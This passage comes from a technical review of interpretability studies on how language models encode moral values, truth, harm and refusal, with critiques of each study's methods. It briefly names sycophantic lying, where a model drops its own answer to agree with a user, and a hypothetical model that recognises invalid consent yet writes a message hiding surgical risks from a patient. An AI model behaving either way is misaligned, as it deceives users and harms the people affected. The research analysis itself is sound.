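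The count does not rule out collapse, although the paper says it does. If all six directions had a cosine of 0.99 with each other, subtracting the average would remove nearly everything, but the small remainders would still spread evenly over five dimensions. The count is five for any set of equal cosines below 1, so only the cosines themselves rule out collapse.

Nor does it help that the first principal component, computed without subtracting the average, covers about 38% of the six directions' squared length, against 18% for random directions. As the paper acknowledges, for k directions with roughly equal cosines c, this share is

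(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

which for k = 6 and c = 0.26 is 0.38. It restates the mean cosine in another form.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the foundations fall into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson compared the mean cosine within the groups with the mean cosine between them, and ranked the theory's split among all ten ways of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. Even if the theory's split had ranked first, the p-value would have been 0.10, so the test could not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold on any data.

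The p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, and the theory's split never ranked higher than fourth. This is only weak evidence against the two groups. The most consistent pairing, found in 10 of 16 layers, was care with sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups.

### The same foundations in 14 models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty, and about 200 more about breaches of ordinary social norms. Each foundation's vector was the difference in means between its scenarios and the social-norm ones. They then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

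Every foundation was separable to some extent in every base model, and Yu and colleagues take this as support for moral pluralism over the theory that all morality comes down to harm. But the separation was weak. The median AUROC across the seven base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, where 0.5 is chance. Even these figures come from the best layer for each foundation, chosen from the layers where the vector ranked the posts in the right direction. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking was reversed in a third of the layers.

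They also made vectors that contrast one foundation directly with another, and measured roughly how many standard deviations separated the two sets of posts. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart, but loyalty and authority were only 0.07 apart. The gap between loyalty and authority was at most 0.27 in any of the 14 models. Sanctity was separated from the other foundations in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. So the theory's two groups did not appear here either. This evidence is broader than Reblitz-Richardson's, but the 14 models are far from independent tests because they learned from much the same web text.

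The small gap between loyalty and authority means that a vector made to distinguish them in short scenarios could barely do so on Reddit posts. Their directions could still be distinct. The scenarios may not have captured the relevant difference, or the people who labelled the posts may have applied the two labels inconsistently. In OLMo-2 1B, loyalty and authority were also the closest pair, but their cosine was only 0.33 at layer 7 and 0.42 at the last layer. The pattern seems to vary from pair to pair, which a single average would hide.

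Yu and colleagues then steered the models and had them answer a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, agreement with the foundation's items rose in proportion to the strength of steering. This test was lenient, because a combination counted as a success if any one layer showed this pattern. They also scored each vector only on its own foundation, so a single general moral vector could have passed for all five. The competing-target test was designed to expose this problem.

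Another of their experiments partly avoids this problem by steering with the difference between care and authority, which cancels whatever the two have in common. According to the psychological literature, this should make a model favor universalism and benevolence more and tradition and conformity less. The effects had the predicted sign in 64 of 84 comparisons. Chance would give about 42, though the comparisons overlap. So the components specific to each value have some effect of their own, at least for this pair. However, the same steering shifted the models' descriptions of their own politics in the predicted direction in only 4 of 14 cases.

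### English, Chinese and a second shared axis

*The Straight and Narrow* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared the five moral foundations in English and Chinese in Llama-3.1. A language model wrote sentences around words from a dictionary of moral terms in each language, giving each opening a virtuous and a vicious ending. For example, someone at an animal shelter either volunteers to help or ignores the animals.

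A probe trained to choose among ten classes, the virtue and the vice of each moral foundation, was right 65.6% of the time in English and about 63% in Chinese. That is far above the 10% expected by chance but far below the near-perfect scores of probes that only have to distinguish one foundation from neutral text. Detecting that a sentence is about morality is much easier than detecting which value it concerns. Authority and loyalty were again hard to tell apart.

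Hu and colleagues computed a vector for each moral foundation by subtracting the average activation for its vicious sentences from the average for its virtuous ones. Adding one foundation's vector also changed the probe's readings for other foundations. The fairness and loyalty vectors raised the reading for virtuous authority, and all the vectors lowered the reading for violations of sanctity.

A shared component would have these effects, but it probably isn't the one Reblitz-Richardson found. Reblitz-Richardson contrasted moral with neutral sentences, so the resulting directions could share moral subject matter. Both sides of Hu and colleagues' contrast concern morality, so the subject matter cancels out and the directions are more likely to share approval. There may therefore be at least two shared axes, one for whether a text concerns morality and another for whether the conduct in it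 is good, and the choice of contrast determines which one a researcher finds. The axis for good conduct would fit the workshop study described earlier, which interpreted the subspace shared by six moral systems as endorsement.

Hu and colleagues also had the model describe the vectors in words, and they count the answers as evidence that each vector captures its foundation. The descriptions of the fairness vector and the authority vector both began with justice. The prompt asked for a "moral keyword or ethical principle", so almost any vector would probably have produced a moral answer.

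Hu and colleagues' main result is that probes transferred unevenly between the languages. For care, Chinese probes were 28 percentage points more accurate on English text than English probes were on Chinese text. For betrayal, the vice opposed to loyalty, the gap was 29 points. English probes transferred better for the virtues of sanctity and authority, by 30 and 22 points. Probes for violations of sanctity transferred well in both directions, and probes for cheating transferred badly in both. They attribute the differences to culture. The Chinese idea of care, for instance, includes the Confucian virtue of *ren*, which covers broad duties of benevolence, so a Chinese probe should detect the narrower English idea but not the reverse.

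This may be right, but uneven transfer can also occur when both languages use the same direction. Suppose that English sentences score 6 along it when they express care and 2 when they don't, while Chinese sentences score 3.5 and 1. An English probe's cut-off would be 4 and a Chinese probe's 2.25. The Chinese probe then classifies all the English sentences correctly, but the English probe classifies every Chinese sentence as not expressing care.

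Reblitz-Richardson found a similar problem between two styles of English. Probes trained on plain statements performed near chance on short narratives about authority and loyalty. Yet the same directions ranked a moral narrative above its neutral counterpart more than 95% of the time, a test that uses no cut-off. Reporting ranking accuracy for English and Chinese would show whether the directions themselves differ.

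The labels don't fully match either. The Chinese dictionary counts an official who refuses bribes as loyal, while an English speaker would more likely think of fairness. Poor transfer for loyalty might then come from a disagreement between dictionaries rather than from the model's geometry.

### Probes that learn the template

Probes for whole ethical theories have similar problems. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan studied probes for five ethical frameworks and found that they transferred unevenly from one framework to another. At face value, this is what we'd expect if the frameworks had separate directions with a shared component. A probe for one framework should work on all the others if they share a single direction, and on none of them if their directions have nothing in common.

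But those probes partly relied on surface features of the benchmark's templates. If every question about duty is a request followed by an excuse, and every question about justice is a claim about what someone deserves, a probe trained on the duty questions can learn which excuses sound reasonable. Its accuracy on the justice questions will then depend on how similar the two formats are, and the two frameworks might seem unrelated only because their questions look different. To separate the effects of framework and format, researchers would need to present the same scenarios in the same wording under every framework.

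Vectors for single values can also pick up the topics of the texts used to make them. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, asked GPT-4o to write texts with and without the value of security. Of the 25 most frequent context words in the texts with the value, 22, including "online", "digital" and "financial", were not among the 25 most frequent in the texts without it. A vector made from these texts would have partly represented computers and money.

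They then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text so that the setting stayed the same but the people in it acted on the opposite value. This reduced the number of unmatched words from 22 to 8, and those left in the positive texts were mostly relevant ones like "safe" and "secure". But the words that now stood out in the negative texts included "freely" and "unpredictability", so the contrast had become something like security against freedom. A freedom vector made by the same method would tend to point the opposite way, partly because the method itself contrasts the two values.

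### Twenty values on a circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values makes more precise predictions than Moral Foundations Theory. It arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones, such as independence and conformity, on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering vectors for 20 values follow this arrangement. Neighbouring values are 18° apart, so for two values k steps apart the theory predicts

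cosine similarity = cos(k × 18°)

which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 at five steps and −1 at ten.

Because a circle fits in a plane, all 20 values would lie in two dimensions if the vectors matched these predictions perfectly. The values would have distinct directions but share those two dimensions, so removing the direction for one value would disturb nearly all the others.

For each value, Abootorabi and colleagues used 200 questions, each with one answer that argues from the value and one that doesn't. They made vectors with seven methods. Four use activation statistics, such as the difference in means, while the other three instead adjust a vector until the model favours the value-aligned answers. Before comparing angles, they subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one. The table gives the rank correlation between the measured and predicted similarities in Qwen3.5-9B, and the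 percentage-point increase in how often the base models chose the value-aligned answer when steered.

| Method | Correlation, base Qwen | Correlation, instruction-tuned Qwen | Steering gain, Qwen | Steering gain, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics: sparse-autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Statistics: difference in means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Statistics: rotation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
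| Statistics: continuous path | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| Optimised: preference objective | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Optimised: gradient descent | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| Optimised: one-step approximation | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The statistical vectors partly follow the circle, but the optimised ones don't. The correlation drops in every row after instruction tuning. For difference-in-means vectors, the correlation rises with model size within the Qwen3.5 family, from 0.25 in the smallest model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one, but the much larger Gemma-4-31B reaches only 0.38.

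Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that optimised vectors take shortcuts, because they steer about as well as statistical ones without having the right geometry. Two of the three optimised methods do steer about as well on Qwen. On Llama, however, three of the four statistical methods gained more than twice as much as any optimised one, so the optimised vectors may simply be worse there.

Another possible explanation is that a difference in means approximates the direction in which the model stores a value, while an optimised vector points in the direction to which later layers respond most. The two vectors can differ without either being a shortcut. In any case, the measured angles between a model's value vectors depend heavily on the extraction method.

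A rank correlation of 0.51 is moderate, and the published p-value of less than 10⁻¹³ overstates its certainty because it assumes that the 190 pairs of values are independent observations, when they all come from the same 20 vectors. Shuffling the value labels would be a fairer test. I expect the correlation would remain significant, but with a much less extreme p-value.

Part of the circle may also come from the texts. Almost all the examples come from about 9,300 arguments that people had labelled with the values they express. These arguments yielded about 25,500 examples, so each served as an example of nearly three values on average. If labellers tend to assign neighbouring values to the same argument, the vectors for those values will be similar because they share texts. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the correlations fell but were still significant,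 and the difference between statistical and optimised vectors remained.

### What subtracting the average hides

Subtracting the average vector made sense because people had written nearly all the value-aligned answers and a language model had written nearly all the others, so the 20 raw vectors probably all contained a difference between human and machine writing. The subtraction doesn't create the circle. If the 20 vectors had unrelated directions and equal lengths, subtracting their average would give every pair the same cosine of about −0.05.

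But it does remove the shared component, so the result can't tell us how close the values are to collapse. If the shared component makes up a fraction q of each vector's squared length, then

raw cosine = q + (1 − q) × cosine after subtraction

If two values on opposite sides of the circle have a cosine of −1 after subtraction and q is 0.8, their raw cosine is 0.6. One researcher using the raw vectors could therefore report that independence and conformity have similar vectors, another could report after subtraction that their vectors are opposite, and both could be right about the same model.

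The study's behavioural test involves a similar subtraction. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value, measured the effect on the other 19, then subtracted each vector's average effect and each target's average response. For the statistical vectors, the remaining effects followed the circle, with compatible values rising together and opposed ones falling. The optimised vectors showed almost no such pattern. These results are good evidence that the specific components influence behaviour. But the subtraction would remove the entire effect of a vector that raised all 20 values equally, so the test can't show how much of the steering was general.

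They also checked the two groups of Moral Foundations Theory, using a revised list that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. This time the groups appeared. With the statistical methods, cosines were 0.04 to 0.10 higher within groups than between them. This conflicts with the two earlier studies, but the sample is again tiny. There are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into a group of two and a group of four, as the revised theory does, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below about 0.07. It is still unclear whether language models reproduce the theory's groups.

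### One vector per value

None of these studies could have shown that a value needs more than one dimension, because their methods return one vector per value. Six foundations give six vectors, and 20 Schwartz values give 20. The number of dimensions the vectors span therefore depends partly on how many values the researcher included.

Suppose a model represents freedom from pressure along (1, 0, 0), information along (0, 1, 0) and loyalty along (0, 0, 1), and judges consent from the first two. A researcher who extracts one vector per value might get (1, 1, 0) for consent and (0, 0, 1) for loyalty. These vectors are perpendicular, but they span only two of the three dimensions the model uses, so they don't show that each value is a single direction. The consent vector gives the same score to a patient who is informed but coerced, at (0, 1, 0), and one who is uncoerced but deceived, at (1,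 0, 0), although the model represents them differently.

Values can have distinct directions without occupying separate dimensions. In the Schwartz circle, for example, 20 values with 20 distinct directions could all lie in one plane. Finding that many values together span a subspace doesn't show that each value is a single direction. To learn how many dimensions a value such as consent takes up, researchers have to look for variation within that value.

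## Does one value concept need more than one dimension?

If a model's activations for stories about consent vary within a plane, the plane could represent two one-dimensional features that both matter for consent, or one feature that a single number can't describe. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition that distinguishes these cases.

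### Irreducible features

On their definition, a feature with several dimensions is reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into two parts, a and b, in either of two ways:

- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) × p(b). The latitude and longitude of places could be an example.
- A mixture: a and b are never active together. If a model had one axis for each breed of dog, a text about a poodle would be active on only one of them.

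A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it in either way. The standard example is the days of the week, which lie in calendar order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Each day is about 51 degrees from the next, and its two coordinates are the cosine and sine of its angle. The coordinates depend on each other, since a day whose first coordinate is 1 must have 0 as its second. They remain dependent however the axes are turned, because a rotated circle is the same circle.

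Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no definition with two scores, which measure how close a feature is to being separable and how close it is to being a mixture. When they ranked 1,000 clusters of sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 by these scores, the weekday cluster came 9th. Their clear examples are days, months and years, none of which is a value concept.

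They also tested whether models use the circle. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. In early layers, moving the activation to another day's place on the circle, and setting everything outside the circle to its average, changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the same circle but got only 8 of 49 right, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to use it for this task.

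More recent work suggests that the circle is seven separate points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's early-layer activations around the circle at constant speed. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but for clock times it was at most 6 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

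Seven points on a circle, one for each day of the week, still need a plane, but they make a weaker case for an irreducible feature because a line through any two of them contains 2/7 of the days, which brings the feature closer to a mixture. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete, so a concept that comes in degrees may behave differently. Still, a smooth shape fitted through a model's activations may pass through regions that no text occupies. For example, the point midway between a coerced patient and a deceived one might not correspond to any story.

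In the toy model of consent, the cases where the patient agrees lie in a plane with one axis for information and one for freedom. If deception and coercion occur independently in the stories, the plane is separable. If no story contains both, the plane is a mixture, like the breeds of dog. It is reducible in both cases, even though an earlier section showed that no smaller structure passes the removal test. So consent can need two dimensions even when each is an ordinary one-dimensional feature.

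The result also depends on the texts. In real life, people who lie to a patient may often pressure the patient too, in which case the two axes are not independent. A researcher who balances the stories so that lying and pressure vary separately makes the axes independent by design. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. This is a serious limitation for values, because we want to know how the model uses the plane.

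### Harmfulness: 55 probes and one direction

Harm is a useful test case because it is among the value concepts most likely to have many parts. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, from racial hate to employment scams, on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data. The researchers then computed the effective rank of the 55 probe vectors, the smallest number of perpendicular directions that accounts for a chosen share of their total squared length. With the share set at 95%, the effective rank was one in every layer except the second-to-last.

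This is close to complete collapse. The previous section's formula gives a mean cosine of about 0.95 when the main direction has 95% of the squared length. The mean cosine for the six moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B is 0.26.

But the probes may have collapsed because of how Shah and colleagues trained them. They trained each probe on only ten harmful prompts and always took the safe examples from the same dataset of everyday instructions. Anything that distinguishes that dataset from the harmful questions would appear in all 55 vectors. The probes for weapons (at layer 16) and data theft (at layer 19) shared nine of their ten most activating words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the", which supports this explanation. When Shah and colleagues combined the probes into one classifier and tested it on other datasets, its mean accuracy fell to 65%.

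Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probes were accurate too, which they take as a sign that each kind of harm has further, possibly nonlinear, structure. However, 20 prompts in a space of 4,096 dimensions can usually be separated along many different directions, so we would expect a second probe to succeed even if a kind of harm had only one dimension.

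Steering along the main direction could make all of the model's answers to 100 harmful prompts safe. But removing that direction only changed the number of safe answers from 89 to 91, and removing the span of all 55 directions had the same effect. If the model relied on this subspace to recognise harm, removing it should have made a clear difference. The experiment shows that the main direction is useful for steering, but not that the model represents harm there.

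### Truth and the word "not"

Truth is the best-studied case of a concept that seemed to need two dimensions. Probes trained on statements like "Paris is in France" often fail on statements that contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained this in 2024 with two directions, a general one, G, and one whose meaning depends on whether the statement is negated, P. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Then, leaving out the average activation,

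activation ≈ t × G + (t × p) × P

| Statement | t | p | t × p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |

For affirmative statements, t and t × p are equal, so a probe trained on them learns the sum G + P. For negated statements, the truth direction is G − P. If G and P are perpendicular, the dot product of these two directions is |G|² − |P|². When P is longer than G, this is negative, and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones.

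Vicidomini (2026, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*) found this reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A truth direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.98 on other affirmative statements but 0.08 on negated ones. G, the component shared by both statement types, reached 0.95 on the negated ones by itself. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If the two directions have equal lengths, P, the component that changes sign under negation, makes up about 71% of the squared length of each.

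The last column of the table suggests that P can be described more simply as tracking the truth of the claim before negation. The product t × p is 1 whenever the sentence names the right country, whether or not it contains "not". *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) supports this reading. It reports three perpendicular directions in Llama-2 that together encode truth and polarity. The second separates statements by the truth of the un-negated claim and the third by the presence of "not", so the first presumably encodes the truth of the whole statement.

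In a balanced set of these four kinds of statement, t and t × p are statistically independent, so the "truth plane" is separable and therefore reducible. It represents two related concepts, and truth itself may need only one of the two dimensions.

The directions appear in an order that fits this account. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explained across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, P explained about 38% and G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about a third. By the middle layers, G dominated and P's share was falling. The model apparently computes whether the city and country match first, and then takes the "not" into account. A researcher who looked only at layer 12 would see this computation partly finished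 and report a two-dimensional concept.

G may also be a combination of other features. Bürger accepted this possibility in a discussion of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, since no one can test every possible change in the texts.

Vicidomini also argues that truth takes up more dimensions when a model knows less. On 45 pairs of common facts, the main direction of the true-false differences had an AUROC of 0.94, against 0.99 for a full linear probe. On more obscure statements, of which the model completed only 32% correctly, the figures were 0.79 and 0.85. The gap barely grew, from 0.05 to 0.06, though it reached 0.20 when Vicidomini mixed two different datasets. But a linear probe also uses a single direction, given by its weights, so the gap shows only that the main direction isn't the best one for classifying truth, not that truth needs several dimensions.

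### General and specific truth directions

Poor transfer between two narrow truth probes doesn't rule out a common direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement in Llama-3.3-70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but nearly all of them failed on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user (AUROC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them.

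Ying and colleagues also removed the directions that worked for every kind of statement and found others that worked for only one kind. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist. Consent could likewise have one direction that covers surgery, sex and contracts, and others that each apply to only one of them.

The "ethical truths" make the general direction harder to interpret. The dataset labels "I told the jury the correct information" as true because the behaviour it describes is ethical. A direction that groups this sentence with "A triangle has three sides" may represent something broader than truth, such as whether anything is wrong with a sentence.

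Their comparison of cosines matters for most of the studies in this report. The ordinary cosine between two probes predicted only moderately well how each would perform on the other's data (R² = 0.56). A version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it predicted this almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). For example, if the activations vary only in their first coordinate, the probes (1, 2) and (1, −2) rank every text identically, even though their cosine is −0.6. A low cosine between two probes is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things.

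The specific directions worked slightly better for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B, they raised the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The test used factual questions, which put the general direction at a disadvantage because it also had to cover sycophancy.

### Refusal: one control, several styles

Refusal is a behaviour, not a value, but researchers have studied its geometry in more detail than that of any value. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular.

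Joad and colleagues found that steering along different refusal directions had nearly the same effect. Stronger steering made the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and this trade-off was similar for every direction. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. For example, one led it to cite a policy, while another led it to ask for missing information.

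Both results make sense if the directions share a large component. With 11 vectors and a mean cosine of 0.5, the shared component accounts for (1 + 10 × 0.5)/11, or 55%, of their squared length. Moving an activation along any one vector therefore also moves it about 0.74 times as far along the shared direction. The components specific to each vector can affect the style of the refusal without much affecting whether the model refuses.

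The cosines are weak evidence of a shared core, though, because ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison, and the previous section showed that a shared comparison set can produce a cosine of 0.5 between unrelated concepts. Better evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, where many of the features active during refusal recurred across categories and a long tail of others were specific to particular categories. The shared core may not account for every refusal, since the model still declined many of the incomplete and unsupported requests after Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals.

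In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *From Directions to Cones* reports similar cones for truth, where interventions reliably changed models' answers about simple facts.

A concept can be one-dimensional even if adding any direction from a multidimensional cone increases it. Suppose later layers measure refusal along a single direction r. We can choose five mutually perpendicular vectors that each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with r. Combining them with positive weights gives a five-dimensional cone of directions. Every direction in the cone points partly along r, so adding it increases refusal.

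This can't easily explain everything Wollschläger and colleagues found, because they also required that removing a direction have an effect. If an activation lies along r, removing one of the five vectors leaves 80% of it in place. They also found that removing one direction in early layers could weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers between them are nonlinear. When they searched for directions that didn't affect each other in this way, they still found several. Refusal probably involves more than one mechanism, although a search that optimises for an effect may find mechanisms the model seldom uses.

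### What refusal and moral judgment draw on

A model may also represent a concept in several dimensions and act on only one of them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help managing it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied the part of the activation within a moral subspace from one request to the other, widening the subspace step by step. He measured the change along two directions, one for the decision to refuse and one for approving or disapproving. The table gives the share of the full effect reproduced at each step.

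| Directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more directions from the moral subspace kept increasing the effect on moral judgment, but the effect on refusal levelled off after three directions. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions did. So in this model refusal seems to depend on harm, together with other information from outside the moral subspace, while judgment uses a wider range of moral content.

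The moral subspace and the refusal direction also formed at different stages of training. OLMo-3's moral subspace had formed by the end of pretraining, and later training only rotated it by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of just 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model, so later training must have built most of it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the moral subspace reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the refusal effect. Refusal in Llama apparently depends on a broad range of moral content. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between and were too uncertain to classify. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the evidence that refusal depends on harm is only correlational.

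The contrast within OLMo-3 is less certain than the table suggests. The levelling-off appeared in both batches of request pairs, but Reblitz-Richardson computed only one confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal, and it includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). The experiment also measured internal directions, not answers. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent, which left little refusal behaviour to study.

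If the finding holds, a model's representation of consent could distinguish coerced patients from deceived ones along two separate dimensions, while its decision to help depends on a single harm direction. If a user asked for a friendly message that hides a surgery's risks from a patient, the model might correctly represent the patient's consent as invalid and still write the message. A probe for consent would then measure what the model represents but poorly predict what it does.

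### Values with and without a prompt

A value might also have different dimensions for different ways of expressing it. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared values a model expresses unprompted with values it expresses because a prompt tells it to. They gave models including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B questions from real conversations, once with no system prompt and once with a prompt to prioritise one of ten Schwartz values. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference in means between the two groups gave an intrinsic vector for answers without the system prompt and a prompted vector for answers with it.

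For each value, the intrinsic and prompted vectors overlapped, and adding either one increased the model's expression of the value. To isolate what was specific to each, Han and colleagues removed from each vector its projection onto the other. They also described the plane spanned by the two vectors using a shared axis and a perpendicular axis for their difference. The component unique to the intrinsic vectors made the wording of answers more varied, while the one unique to the prompted vectors made the model follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation.

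Any two vectors can be split this way, so the split alone isn't evidence that a value such as security has two dimensions. The different effects are more informative, but they don't show this either. In the prompted condition, the model follows the instruction only when its answer expresses the value, so the prompted vector also captures instruction-following. A second dimension in a value's vector may therefore belong to a different concept that also varied between the contrasted answers.

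### Why dimension counts disagree

Even for the same model, the number of dimensions can change enormously with the method. Reblitz-Richardson's work on refusal gives three answers for the moral subspace of OLMo-3:

| What was counted | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Dominant direction in differences between moral and neutral texts from one dataset | 1 |
| Span of the average differences from three datasets | 3 |
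| Directions needed for 90% of the variation in the pooled differences | 385 |

None of these counts can be taken as the true number of dimensions. The single direction from one dataset covered only 7.5% of the variation between pairs, and it was dominant only because the rest was spread thinly across many other directions. Three averages can't span more than three dimensions, and a fourth dataset might well have added another. The 90% rule counts every difference between two texts, including differences in characters, objects and wording. Reblitz-Richardson rejected the 385-dimensional subspace because directions for refusal and for the speaker's persona, and even random directions, lay mostly inside it.

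Averaging explains most of the gap, because it keeps the moral component that the pairs share and shrinks the details that differ between them. Counting dimensions from averages therefore gives a lower number than counting them from individual pairs. Shah and colleagues used a 95% rule, which is stricter than Reblitz-Richardson's, and still got one dimension because they applied it to 55 trained probes rather than to individual texts.

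How many dimensions a concept seems to need also depends on which token is read. Vicidomini read activations at the full stop after each statement. Without the full stop, the last token was the answer itself, such as "star" or "planet", and the average gap between the full probe and the single direction fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Truth then looked almost perfectly one-dimensional, but mainly because the measurement was picking up which word the answer was.

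Another common method is to train a probe, remove its direction, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular truth directions this way, all of which worked across their datasets. The method tends to overcount dimensions, because removing a probe's readout direction can leave the stored concept partly intact.

For consent, it would be better to start with two specific contrasts than with a total count. A researcher could make one vector from pairs of stories that differ only in coercion and another from pairs that differ only in deception, then repeat each with new stories to measure the random error. Suppose the two coercion vectors have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, as do the two deception vectors, and the cosine between a coercion vector and a deception vector is 0.45. Correcting for error gives

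0.45 / √(0.9 × 0.9) = 0.5

If one direction encoded both contrasts, the corrected figure would be close to 1. A figure of 0.5 means that at least two dimensions are involved, though the second might only reflect the vocabulary of threats and lies. To test this, the researcher could take a story with valid consent, add each vector separately and ask the model whether the consent is valid and why. If the model gives pressure as the reason with one vector and deception with the other, both dimensions are part of how it judges consent. If the verdict changes but the reason is the same with either vector, a single direction may be enough.

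## Are complex value concepts assembled from simpler features?

If a model tracks coercion along one dimension and deception along another, it has the materials for judging consent, but it still has to put them together. The claim that it builds consent out of simpler features could mean three things:

- The concept's vector is a sum of simpler vectors. Consent is then agreement plus information plus freedom, each with some weight, and its vector lies entirely in the space those three span.
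- The model computes a conjunction feature. Some layer checks whether all the conditions hold and writes the result along a direction of its own.
- The concept exists only as a rule. No activation contains a consent vector, but when the model has to give a verdict, its last layers read the conditions and combine them.

The sum is the easiest of these to find and the least informative. In the earlier toy model, the researcher's averaging made the consent vector an exact sum of the three conditions, even though the model had no feature for consent.

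A conjunction takes very little machinery. A single neuron that computes

max(0, a + i + f − 2)

outputs 1 when agreement, information and freedom are all 1, and 0 in the other seven cases. If this happens in an early layer, later layers can use the result for anything, such as describing the surgeon as honest or refusing a request. If it happens only in the last layers, because someone has asked whether the consent was valid, the result goes straight into the scores for "valid" and "invalid". The second and third claims therefore differ mostly in when the model does the combining and whether it can reuse the result. Running the 2×2×2 test on stories that never raise the question of consent would help to tell them apart.

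A conjunction feature can also be mistaken for a sum of simpler features. Suppose the model has a conjunction feature on a fourth axis. The consent vector, which is the average valid case minus the average invalid one, is then (4/7, 4/7, 4/7, 1), and the three condition axes account for only 49% of its squared length. But a researcher might measure each condition by comparing valid consent with stories in which only that condition fails. This gives (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which all include the conjunction feature. Their span accounts for 94% of the consent vector's squared length, so consent would look like an almost perfect sum of the three conditions.

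### Moral dilemmas and their components

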